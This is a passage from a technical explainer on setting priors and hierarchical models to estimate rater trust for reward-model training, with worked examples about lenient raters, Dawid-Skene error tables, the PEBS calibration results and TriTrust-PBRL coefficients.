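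The lenient rater presents a different problem, because the rater is stable and the scoring is wrong. Recent verdicts are as misleading as old ones. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, offer a method that fits this case better. They assume that some corruption has shifted the data by a limited amount, and they replace the sample size *n* with

1 / (1/*n* + 1/*K*),

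which never exceeds *K*. For success rates near one half, they suggest *K* = 1/(2ε²), where ε is the expected size of the shift. In their example, the true rate is 0.50 and corrupted data arrive at a rate of 0.51. Ordinary updating eventually rejects the true value with near certainty. With ε = 0.02, which gives *K* = 1,250, their method continues to favour it, yet still rejects it when the data arrive at 0.56.

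The bias in the running example is far larger. The lenient rater scores 0.95 with a true accuracy of 0.60, so ε is 0.35 and *K* is about 4, but this figure is rough because the rates are not near one half. Agreement with this generous reward model should count for no more than about four unbiased observations, however many verdicts the learner collects. With that limit, even a prior of n0 = 20 keeps the estimate for the lenient rater at about 0.74. The designer has to guess ε in advance, though, and guessing too high discards good evidence. It therefore makes sense to cap only the evidence from agreement and to count audited verdicts in full.

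### Turning a belief into a mean and a strength

Few designers have a natural sense of n0, but many can say how far off their estimate might be. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for setting priors, lets the user state a mean and a standard deviation and finds the Beta distribution that matches them. The calculation is

n0 = *m* × (1 − *m*) / SD² − 1.

A designer who thinks a rater's accuracy is 0.70, give or take 0.10, gets n0 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. The stronger prior in the example, n0 = 200, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. Many designers would readily set n0 to 200 but hesitate to claim that they know an unfamiliar rater's accuracy so precisely. They may still want a prior that strong to guard against drift, but then they are using it because they distrust the evidence, and discounting the evidence directly would be clearer.

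A designer can also set the prior from a range, if they say how likely the true value is to fall within it. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) describes a case in which modellers expected a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and chose Beta(8, 8), which has n0 = 16 and puts 95% of its weight between 0.27 and 0.73. If they had meant 1/3 to 2/3 as the 95% range, they would have needed roughly Beta(17, 17), which is about twice as strong.

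A designer can also set the prior by imagining a sample of results. The review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) traces this method to work by Robert Winkler in 1967, which compared several ways of obtaining a Beta prior from an expert. In one, the expert states a mean and then says how it would change after a hypothetical result. Suppose a designer starts at 0.70 and would move to 0.80 if the rater got 20 out of 20 audited items right. Then (0.70 × n0 + 20)/(n0 + 20) = 0.80, which gives n0 = 40. If this value of n0 differs greatly from the one obtained through the standard deviation, the designer should reconsider both before using either.

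People who set priors bring their own biases. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) mentions the tendency to give more weight to recently witnessed events, and suggests consulting a group for a wider view. *bayprior* can combine several people's priors by averaging their curves. Suppose one designer expects an accuracy of 0.60 and another 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their priors have strengths of 95 and 63. The average has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.11, and a single Beta distribution with those values has a strength of only about 16. The wider spread appropriately reflects the designers' disagreement, but the single curve peaks near 0.70, a value that neither considered likely. *bayprior* therefore also measures how much the experts' curves overlap, and advises reporting the disagreement separately when there is little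 overlap.

### When raters should start from different priors

Each rater can have a different prior. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) uses a separate α and β for each expert. Past audits are the best reason to set separate priors, because their results can be added directly to the counts. If a rater got 45 of 50 audited items right on an earlier project, a prior of Beta(14, 6) becomes Beta(59, 11), with a mean of 0.84 and a strength of 70. If the earlier project was only loosely similar, the designer might count each old verdict as half a verdict, which gives a mean of 0.81 and a strength of 45.

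Credentials are weaker grounds for raising a prior mean. A medical degree probably raises accuracy on medical questions but may do little for judgements of tone, so a designer should check some degree holders on audited items before raising the mean for all of them. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) applies the same Beta model to groups as well as individuals, so a newcomer's prior can be based on the record of similar people.

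The starting trust value for an account with no known history affects how raters behave. If the lenient rater's audited trust has settled near 0.60 and new accounts start at 0.70, the rater gains by opening another account. Starting unknown accounts at or below the level that poor raters reach removes this incentive. At 0.50, a new account has no influence under the log-odds rule until some evidence arrives. The learner should store the number of verdicts along with the trust value. Cairn similarly gives an unrated service a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, which distinguishes it from a service that many people have found mediocre.

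Giving each rater a separate prior can put raters in the right order at the start, but biased evidence still reverses that order later. Suppose a designer sets the prior means at the true accuracies, 0.90 for the careful rater and 0.60 for the lenient one, both with n0 = 200. After 100 agreement-based verdicts each, trust is 0.79 for the careful rater and 0.72 for the lenient one, so the order is still right. The lenient rater overtakes the careful one after about 158 verdicts each.

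### Priors in use

Published systems mostly use weak priors, and they differ in what they count as evidence.

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models understand emotion in videos. Annotators compared pairs of videos, for example on which was more positive, and could also call them similar. The method estimates the videos' scores and each annotator's reliability together. Reliability is the probability that the annotator judges according to those scores instead of picking one of the three answers at random, so it differs slightly from trust as defined above. An annotator with reliability 0.90 would be right about 93% of the time on a pair with an obvious answer, because some random picks are correct.

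The prior on reliability is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83 and n0 = 12. The method looks for the most probable value instead of the mean, and for this prior that value is 0.90. The search starts from 0.50. A parameter, λ, multiplies the prior's term in the objective. With λ = 1, the value Gao and colleagues used, the term acts like nine observations of proper judgement and one of guessing. With λ = 20 it would act like 180 and 20, so a designer can adjust the prior's strength without changing its most probable value.

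At λ = 1, the prior probably had little effect on the reliability estimates of annotators who made many comparisons. Gao and colleagues collected 35,639 comparisons over six subtasks, about 5,900 per subtask, and estimated reliability separately for each subtask. Even if 50 annotators had shared a subtask equally, each would have made nearly 120 comparisons. They acknowledge that the resulting reliability is a model estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy. It rises when an annotator's answers fit the scores the method has inferred. The method has some protection against this circularity because it fixes the scores of 383 reference videos at values from direct human ratings, and 30% of the scheduled comparisons involve one of these videos.

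Subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning about uncertain sources, reaches the same formula by another route. It splits an opinion about a source into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, use it to train an agent on yes-or-no feedback from several trainers. With *s* pieces of positive evidence and *f* of negative,

belief = *s*/(*s* + *f* + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(*s* + *f* + 2),

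and trust is belief plus uncertainty multiplied by a base rate, *a*. Putting these together gives (2*a* + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*), which is the Beta formula with *m* = *a* and n0 = 2. The base rate is thus a prior mean under another name. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) describes it as coming from existing impressions without solid evidence, such as prejudice or hearsay, and also fixes the uncertain evidence at 2. At that strength the impression soon stops mattering. With a base rate of 0.70, the lenient rater would pass 0.85 after three verdicts.

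Guo and colleagues' method has no correct answers to learn from, so it counts agreement with the system's combined verdict as positive evidence for a trainer. To limit early mistakes, it weights each piece of evidence by the system's confidence in that verdict, and it relies more on simple weighted voting while uncertainty is high. They tested the method on 1,000 questions with 50 simulated trainers, each answering about a tenth of the questions. It was nearly always more accurate than majority voting, but the voting methods did slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. Because there were no real differences to find in that case, learning trust only added noise, which a stronger prior would have reduced. None of the simulated trainers favoured one answer, so the experiment does not show how the method handles lenient raters.

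Li (2026) also uses n0 = 2 in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. Each AI judge starts at Beta(1, 1), but Li updates only on items with known answers, which makes the weak prior much safer. On the smallest of the four benchmarks, each judge had up to 175 such items.

| System | Prior mean | Prior strength | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.83 | 12 | Fit with jointly estimated scores, partly tied to reference videos |
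| Guo and colleagues | The chosen base rate | 2 | Agreement with the combined verdict, scaled by confidence |
| Li | 0.50 | 2 | Correctness on labelled items |
| Chard and colleagues | 0.50 | 2, plus a further pull towards 0.50 | Other agents' ratings, with a three-day half-life |

### From trust to a voting weight

The rule used earlier gives a rater with trust *t* a weight of ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). Berend and Kontorovich credit it to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it minimises the chance of a wrong group decision if the raters' accuracies are known, their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich prove that when accuracies are uncertain and follow Beta distributions, the best weight is ln(α/β), where α and β are the updated counts. This is the same rule with the posterior mean in place of *t*.

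In the running example, the weights turn modest differences in trust into larger differences in influence.

| Prior strength | Lenient rater's weight | Careful rater's weight | Lenient rater's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.29 | 0.37 | 86% |
| 200 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Infinite | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |

Small changes in trust have a large effect on a rater's weight when trust is near 1. Moving from 0.70 to 0.71 adds 0.05 to the weight, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. A single rater at 0.99 outvotes five raters at 0.70, and one at 0.999 outvotes eight. Without a prior, a rater who got ten out of ten items right would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight.

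A prior prevents this by including imagined wrong verdicts. If a rater has agreed with the reward model every time, β still equals its starting value, n0 × (1 − *m*), which limits the weight. The table shows the result after 100 agreements in a row.

| Prior | Imagined wrong verdicts | Weight after 100 agreements | Raters at 0.70 whom this rater outvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 4.62 | 5 |
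| Beta(10, 2) | 2 | 4.01 | 4 |
| Beta(14, 6) | 6 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Beta(140, 60) | 60 | 1.39 | 1 |

Beta(10, 2) is six times as strong as Beta(1, 1), but it limits trust in a rater with a perfect record only slightly more, because most of its imagined verdicts are correct. A designer worried about raters who copy the reward model should therefore check β as well as n0.

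## Sharing information across raters with a hierarchical model

A designer who sets a separate prior for each rater has to guess the accuracy of people whose work nobody has checked. Other raters' records can replace part of this guesswork. If most earlier raters were right between 70% and 90% of the time, a new one probably will be too. A hierarchical model uses this information by treating each rater's reliability as a draw from a population distribution, usually estimated from the raters' own data. This approach needs much less data, but it also lets lenient raters change the starting trust of everyone who joins after them.

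### How much to pool

A case study for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, compares three ways of estimating several success rates at once. With complete pooling, the learner assumes all raters are equally accurate and estimates a single accuracy for all of them. With no pooling, it estimates each rater's accuracy separately. With partial pooling, it estimates how similar the raters are and moves each rater's estimate towards the common mean, moving it further when the raters are more similar.

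Suppose raters average 80% on audited items and a new rater gets three out of five right. Complete pooling puts trust at 0.80 and no pooling puts it at 0.60. Partial pooling gives

trust = *w* × (the rater's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the population mean), with *w* = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance in true accuracy between raters, and V is the sampling variance, which is the variance in a rater's score due to chance alone. For a rater with a true accuracy of 0.8, V is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by the number of items. The table assumes τ² = 0.01, which means a standard deviation of 0.10 in raters' true accuracy.

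| Audited items | V | Shrinkage weight *w* | Trust in a rater who scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.0064 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

For *n* items, *w* is *n*/(*n* + 16), so the shrinkage acts almost exactly like a Beta prior with a strength of 16, except that the strength now comes from the measured spread between raters. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the same formula would give a strength of 64.

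Luck inflates the variance of the observed scores, so the learner has to subtract the average V to get τ². With five items per rater, the scores would have a variance of about 0.04, about three quarters of it from luck. When records are short, the learner should also compute V from the population's accuracy. A rater who got five out of five right has an observed error rate of zero, and using that rate would make V zero and *w* equal to 1, so even a very short perfect record would get no shrinkage.

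### A table of error rates for each rater

These calculations use audited items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with the harder case in which nobody knows the correct answers. They considered medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and disagree.

The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a table with the probability of each answer for each true category. With only approval and rejection, two numbers per rater are enough to specify the table.

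| | Approves a good output | Approves a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lenient rater | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To fit the tables, the learner starts with a rough guess about each output, such as the share of raters who approved it. It treats those guesses as true and computes every rater's table, along with the overall share of good outputs. It then uses the tables to revise its guess about each output, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

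Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through the step that revises the guesses. An item belongs to category 1 with probability 0.2 and to category 2 with probability 0.8. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The learner multiplies each starting probability by the chance that each rater would have answered this way:

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

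category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 1 therefore has a probability of only 0.11, although two of the three raters chose it. Those two often choose category 1 when the truth is category 2, and the third rater is more reliable.

A lenient rater's approval multiplies both lines by 1.00, so it changes nothing. This is an advantage over a single trust value, which gives the lenient rater a weight of 0.41 under the log-odds rule even when the trust value matches the rater's true accuracy.

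Designers can put priors on the tables too. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents a software package whose default prior has the weight of eight observations and assumes that every rater is right 60% of the time in every category. Suppose a lenient rater approves all 100 outputs they see, 60 good and 40 bad, and the learner knows which are which. The estimated approval rates are then (4.8 + 60)/68 = 0.95 for good outputs and (3.2 + 40)/48 = 0.90 for bad ones, so an approval from this rater multiplies the odds that an output is good by only 1.06.

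Without known answers, the model needs at least three informative raters. Two raters who judge the same outputs produce three independent frequencies (how often both approve, only the first does, or only the second does), but the model has five unknowns: two rates for each rater and the share of good outputs. Adding a third informative rater gives seven frequencies and seven unknowns, but adding one who always approves doesn't help.

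Like simpler comparisons between raters, the model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If six of ten raters approve whatever flatters them, the model may fit their verdicts best by treating flattery as the hidden category. The fitted tables would then show those six as accurate and the careful raters as erratic. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge a related limit, that the model cannot separate truth from lies when too many raters always give the wrong answer.

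Large tables need a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each rater's table has 25 cells. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, fitted the model to five AI judges' ratings of news summaries and found that with 50 summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations.

### The hierarchical version

Partial pooling helps to fill such sparse tables. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, describe the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model as a recipe that could have generated the data:

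1. For each cell of the table, draw a population average and a spread.
2. For each rater, draw a score for that cell from a normal distribution with that average and spread.
3. Turn each row of scores into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum.
4. Draw the true category of each output, and then draw each rater's verdict from the matching row of that rater's table.

If the population averages for a good output are 1.1 for approval and −1.1 for rejection, a typical rater approves good outputs with probability e^1.1/(e^1.1 + e^−1.1) = 0.90. The estimate for a rater with few verdicts stays close to that figure. Fitting the model means finding the averages, spreads, tables and true categories that best explain the verdicts. If raters behave alike, the fitted spreads are small and the model approaches complete pooling. If they differ widely, it approaches the original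 Dawid-Skene model, which does no pooling.

Paun and colleagues compared this model with five others. Among these, the pooled model uses one table for all raters. MACE does no pooling and assumes that a rater either knows the answer or picks one according to personal habit. The item-difficulty model ignores differences between raters, and another model includes both rater and item effects. In three of the four datasets, paid online workers judged word meanings, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and the order of events. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which 294 players gave 43,161 labels to phrases in texts.

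The table gives each model's accuracy against expert labels on two datasets, and how well it predicted held-out labels on two datasets. The prediction score is the log probability per item, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Pooling across raters | Accuracy, entailment | Accuracy, Phrase Detectives | Prediction, word meanings | Prediction, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Complete | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.75 | −5.93 |
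| Dawid-Skene | None | 0.92 | 0.94 | −1.19 | −4.98 |
| MACE | None | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.70 | −4.86 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | Partial | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.63 | −4.71 |
| Item difficulty | Complete | 0.89 | Not run | −0.75 | −5.97 |
| Rater and item effects | Partial | 0.93 | Not run | −0.59 | −4.79 |
| Majority vote | | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |

The models tied on the other two accuracy comparisons, at 0.99 for word meanings and 0.94 for the order of events. Complete pooling did badly wherever raters differed. No pooling had its worst result on word meanings, the smallest dataset. All the workers there were more than 95% accurate, and Dawid-Skene overfitted differences between them that were mostly noise. The hierarchical model did well in both situations, which is the usual argument for using one.

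Phrase Detectives is the exception, and it matters most for lenient raters. The hierarchical model was less accurate there than plain Dawid-Skene, and its estimates of players' accuracy correlated less closely with their actual accuracy (0.76 compared with 0.88). Paun and colleagues attribute this to the mix of players, in which a few skilled players made most of the annotations and many weaker players made the rest. A single bell curve pulls the estimates for both groups towards an average that fits neither. The paper suggests a population distribution with more than one peak, but does not test it.

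The game also had real players who resembled the lenient rater. Seven admitted to spamming. They almost always chose the label for a phrase that introduces something new, which is typically correct for over 60% of phrases, and their median accuracy was 0.55. In the table that Dawid-Skene fitted for one of them, the probability of that label was at least 0.92 whatever the true label was, so the player's answers had almost no effect on the result.

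### Leniency as an offset

When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the learner can separate leniency from responsiveness more simply. *PEBS*, the paper from June 2026 on calibrating reward models, fits a straight line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's prediction + offset + noise.

The offset is the score the rater gives to an output with a predicted reward of zero, and the slope is how much the rater's score changes per unit of predicted reward. Suppose the reward model correctly gives good outputs 1 and bad ones 0. A careful rater who scores them 80 and 30 has a slope of 50 and an offset of 30. A lenient rater who scores them 95 and 85 has a slope of 10 and an offset of 85. A rater who gives everything 100 has a slope of zero.

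The offset captures a rater's leniency. If the learner subtracts the offset before judging reliability, a rater cannot gain trust just by giving high scores. If the learner instead counts agreement first and adjusts for leniency later, it will already have increased its trust in the lenient rater.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the same correction subtracts the agreement that the rater's and the reward model's approval rates would produce by chance. In the running example, both raters then score zero, because chance accounts for all of their agreement with the reward model. The correction stops the lenient rater from gaining trust, but it can't identify the careful one, because this reward model's verdicts are unrelated to merit.

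*PEBS* then shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the population mean, with a separate weight τ²/(τ² + V) for each. It tested the method on PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people rated from 0 to 100, using 1,394 users with at least six ratings each. The table shows the root mean squared error in predicting a user's held-out scores, in points on that scale.

| Calibration of the reward model's predictions | Error |
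|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for all users | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each user | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the mean | 23.33 |

The shrunk estimates reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for all users. Most of that came from giving each user a separate line, which reduced the error by 7.0% even without shrinkage. Shrinkage helped more for users with few ratings. It beat the common line from five ratings onwards, while unshrunk lines needed 20 to match it. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line, so *PEBS* recommends using the common line until a user has given five.

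Most of the gain came from shrinking the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on its own, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Users' offsets had an estimated standard deviation of nearly 11 points (a variance of 115.7), and the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 23.5. If the slope is known, the weight on a user's own offset is therefore about 0.51 after five ratings and 0.84 after 25. A user who is 20 points more generous than average would get a correction of about 10 points after five ratings.

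The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of users. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, so if members of a minority tend to give fewer ratings, it will tend to understate how much their scoring differs. *PEBS* recommends auditing for this where unusual raters matter to a decision.

### Calibration and truthfulness

These tests measure how well a rater's own scores are predicted, which doesn't show whether the rater is truthful. A well-calibrated line would have no error for someone who gives 100 to every false answer. The slope is no better as a measure of truthfulness, since it depends on the reward model's predictions. If the reward model favours flattery, a rater who rewards flattery will have a steep slope.

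Shrinkage also leaves rankings unchanged as long as a rater's slope is positive, because the line then keeps any two predictions in the same order. The calibrated reward model therefore picked the response that the user preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both with the common line and after shrinkage.

Calibration can still affect what an agent learns, because training uses the size of rewards as well as their order. *PEBS* tests this by training a language model against either the uncorrected reward or the shrunk one. With the uncorrected reward, training collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, at a KL divergence (a standard measure of that distance) of 1.0 or more. With the shrunk reward, training remained stable and the model finished 2.16 points higher on the reward used for judging. This is some evidence that correcting scales makes training more stable, but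 the test did not measure whether the model's answers were more accurate.

The gains also depended on the underlying model. In separate tests, *PEBS* treated five response attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were raters. With reward models trained on coherence scores, shrinkage reduced the error in predicting coherence by 42% on Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B, 110% on Yi-1.5-34B, and about 60% on two mixture-of-experts models. The failing models' predictions clustered in a narrow range. This may explain the failures, since a slope is hard to estimate when predictions barely vary, but *PEBS* does not claim to have established the cause. Because the "raters" were attributes, these results don't show how often the method would fail with people. A designer should at least compare the method with a common line on held-out ratings before using it.

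*AGORA* separates leniency from reliability for ratings on a fixed scale. It gives each AI judge a set of thresholds for moving from one rating to the next, which absorb leniency, and a separate number for how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality. Its prior pulls that number towards zero for uninformative judges, so they lose influence instead of drifting towards the average judge. When Ahn added up to eight judges that answered at random, the method's correlation with human ratings of summaries stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, while that of a simple average fell from 0.54 to 0.44. But the method uses no human labels, so it can still count a tendency that most judges share as quality.

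### How the population mean drifts

The greatest weakness of a hierarchical model as a restraint on trust is that it learns the population from the same raters it is meant to restrain. Suppose the designer starts with a population mean of 0.70, and ten raters join. Six are lenient and agree with the generous reward model 95% of the time. Four are careful and agree 57% of the time. If the model learns the mean from these scores, it moves to

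0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.80,

and every new rater starts there. The raters' true average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the designer's guess was better than the learned value.

The learned spread makes the problem worse. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, which corresponds to a prior strength of only about 4. Because the raters appear to differ so much, the model puts little weight on the population and mostly follows each rater's own record. A new lenient rater therefore starts at 0.80 and reaches about 0.93 after 20 verdicts. With the designer's mean of 0.70 and a strength of 20, the same rater would have reached 0.83.

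New raters also gain influence relative to experienced, careful ones. Under the log-odds rule, a rater with trust of 0.80 has a weight of 1.37, compared with 0.85 for a rater with trust of 0.70. After 100 verdicts each, the four careful raters have trust of about 0.58 and a combined weight of 1.26, so a newcomer starting at 0.80 would outvote all four together on the first verdict.

How the model computes the mean can add to the drift. *PEBS* weights each rater's estimate by 1/V, a common choice that gives more influence to people with longer records. If a trust model did the same and computed V from each rater's own score, the mean in this example would be 0.91 even with equal numbers of verdicts, because a rater who almost always agrees would have a small V and so get a large weight. Weighting raters equally avoids that problem but lets one person shift the mean by opening many accounts.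 Adding twenty lenient accounts would raise it from 0.80 to 0.90.

A lenient majority is quite possible when the raters are AI models. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback on students' incorrect programs. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback, but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges, so their mistakes were far from independent. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still be right about 91% of the time. These models were available in 2025, and newer ones may be stricter.

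### Keeping the population in place

The designer can fix part of the population distribution or change the evidence used to estimate it. The table compares these options in the ten-rater example. The last two columns show trust after 100 verdicts. These verdicts come from agreement with the reward model in every row except the bottom one, where they come from audited items.

| Method | A new rater starts at | Prior strength | Lenient rater | Careful rater |
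|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the mean and spread from agreement | 0.80 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Fix the mean, learn the spread | 0.70 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Fix the spread, learn the mean | 0.80 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Fix both | 0.70 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Learn both from audited items | 0.72 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Fixing the mean protects newcomers only at the start. Since the learned spread is still wide, a new lenient rater passes 0.85 after about six verdicts. This option makes most sense when a designer has good reason to choose a particular average but doesn't know how much raters differ.

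Fixing the spread keeps individual raters close to the population mean, but that mean can still move. With a strength of 20 and a learned mean of 0.80, a lenient rater's estimated reliability passes 0.85 after about 10 verdicts, compared with 30 when the mean stays at 0.70. A very narrow spread would hold everyone near 0.80. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) uses this extreme case as a software check. When the prior forces all annotators to have almost the same reliability, the weighted method should give nearly the same results as the unweighted one. If it doesn't, the model is probably misspecified. A designer can run the same check before relying on a narrow spread to limit drift.

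Fixing both turns the hierarchical model back into an ordinary fixed prior for each rater. This prevents one group of raters from affecting another group's starting trust, but the model can no longer learn from the population as a whole. Neither option corrects the order of the two raters, because the individual evidence is still biased.

Learning from audited items corrects the population mean, which settles near the true 0.72. Even 20 audited items per rater would put the estimate for the lenient rater at about 0.64 and for the careful one at 0.85. Both the population and individual estimates need to be updated from audits. If the designer uses audits only for the population and updates individual estimates from agreement, the lenient rater's estimate will again climb above 0.90.

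Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's rates of recognising valid and invalid feedback, together with the share of each model's feedback that was valid. Without human labels, their estimates of that share were wrong by up to 15.8 percentage points, because the fit reproduced the judges' shared leniency. With human labels for one model's feedback, the error fell to about the level of the best voting method, and with labels for five models it fell to 1.2 points. Labelling the output of five models took an estimated 200 hours.

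A population mean takes fewer audited items than individual trust does, and the designer should spread them over many raters. In a population like this one, the standard error of the mean is

√(0.0216/*J* + 0.18/*N*),

where *J* is the number of raters audited and *N* is the total number of audited verdicts. Two hundred verdicts from 10 raters give a standard error of 0.055. The same number from 100 raters gives 0.033. The designer needs at least two verdicts from each rater to separate true differences from luck, and should choose the raters at random so that prolific ones do not dominate.

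Giving each group of raters its own distribution solves the problem that Paun and colleagues found in Phrase Detectives, where one distribution had to cover two kinds of player. How this affects drift depends on the evidence used. Suppose the four careful raters are paid annotators and the six lenient ones are ordinary users. With audited items, new annotators start at 0.90 and new users at 0.60, which is correct. With agreement scores, new annotators start at 0.57 and new users at 0.95, which is worse than starting everyone at 0.80.

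Letting the model discover the groups from agreement also speeds up the drift. After a newcomer's first five agreements, the probability of belonging to the high-scoring group rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and trust rises to 0.93. With a single population prior of mean 0.80 and strength 20, trust would be 0.84. It is safer to define groups by something known in advance, such as how the raters were recruited, and to audit each group separately. If a small group has too few audited raters for a reliable mean, the designer can add another level to the model, so that each group's mean shrinks towards the audited mean for all raters.

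## Keeping learned rater weights near chosen values during training

The priors described so far work by counting verdicts. Many systems instead learn rater weights in the same training run as the reward model, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Because these systems don't count verdicts, a designer can't set a prior by adding imagined ones. The designer can instead add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from chosen values.

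### A trust coefficient for each rater

Feedback for reward models often consists of comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each output a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2.20 gives 0.90. This version treats all raters alike. A rater-specific version multiplies the difference by a coefficient α for each rater *k*:

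P(rater *k* prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B)).

When two outputs' scores differ by 2.20, a rater with α = 1 picks the higher-scoring one 90% of the time, compared with 75% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 0 and 10% for α = −1. Papers often call α trust, but it is not the probability that a rater is correct, which depends on both α and the difference in scores.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, contrast this with an older model called Crowd-BT, which uses a probability directly. If a rater reports their preference faithfully with probability *t* and reverses it otherwise,

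P(rater prefers A to B) = *t* × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − *t*) × σ(r_B − r_A).

The two models differ most on easy pairs. At a difference of 6, a rater with α = 0.5 is right 95% of the time, while one with *t* = 0.75 is right only 75% of the time. The coefficient suits raters who struggle with close pairs, and Crowd-BT those who sometimes click carelessly.

Comparisons remove the effect of pure leniency, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. A rater who likes everything equally must choose at random, so α falls to about zero. Drift can still happen if the rater has another preference that the reward model shares. Suppose the lenient rater from the running example picks the more flattering of two outputs, and the reward model has learned to score flattery highly. To keep the earlier numbers, let the lenient rater agree with the model on 95% of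 pairs and the careful rater on 57%.

### How training changes the coefficient

Write Δ for the difference r_A − r_B, and let *y* be 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Its gradient with respect to α is

(σ(αΔ) − *y*) × Δ,

and training moves α the opposite way, by a small multiple η of this amount.

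Suppose α starts at 0 and the reward model scores a flattering output 2 points above an accurate one. Picking the flattering output raises a rater's α by η × 0.5 × 2 = η, and picking the accurate one lowers it by η. Reversing the scores would reverse these changes. The formula doesn't include the correct verdict, so training can measure a rater only against the reward model's current scores. If the score difference Δ is always 2, the lenient rater's α settles at 1.47, where σ(2α) = 0.95, and the careful rater's at 0.14.

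### TriTrust-PBRL

Hosseini and colleagues built their method, TriTrust-PBRL, on this model. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from comparisons of its behaviour. The coefficients can be negative, so the method can reverse a rater's verdicts as well as follow or ignore them. Reversing helps with an adversarial rater who consistently picks the worse option, since the opposite of each verdict is then informative. Raters don't have to judge the same pairs.

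The basic model leaves the scale of α undetermined, because doubling every coefficient and halving every reward gives the same predictions. TriTrust-PBRL therefore passes each raw coefficient through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and divides the results by the largest absolute value, so at least one rater always has a normalised coefficient of 1 or −1. The method also multiplies each rater's part of the reward loss by a weight proportional to the size of their coefficient. A rater at 0.5 therefore has about a quarter of the influence of a rater at 1. The method blocks the gradient of the reward loss from reaching the coefficients through these weights, so the coefficients change only in response to how well each rater's verdicts match the scores.

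Normalisation does not determine the sign of the rewards and coefficients. Reversing the sign of all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed reward learns to do the opposite of what the designer wants. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting the reward model at zero for every output. The coefficients then have no gradient at first, all raters influence the reward equally, and the larger group of raters determines its sign. The coefficients separate afterwards. The method therefore requires reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones.

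To test this, the researchers simulated four raters and a known reward 200 times for each mixture. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Raters | Correct, starting from zero | Correct, starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

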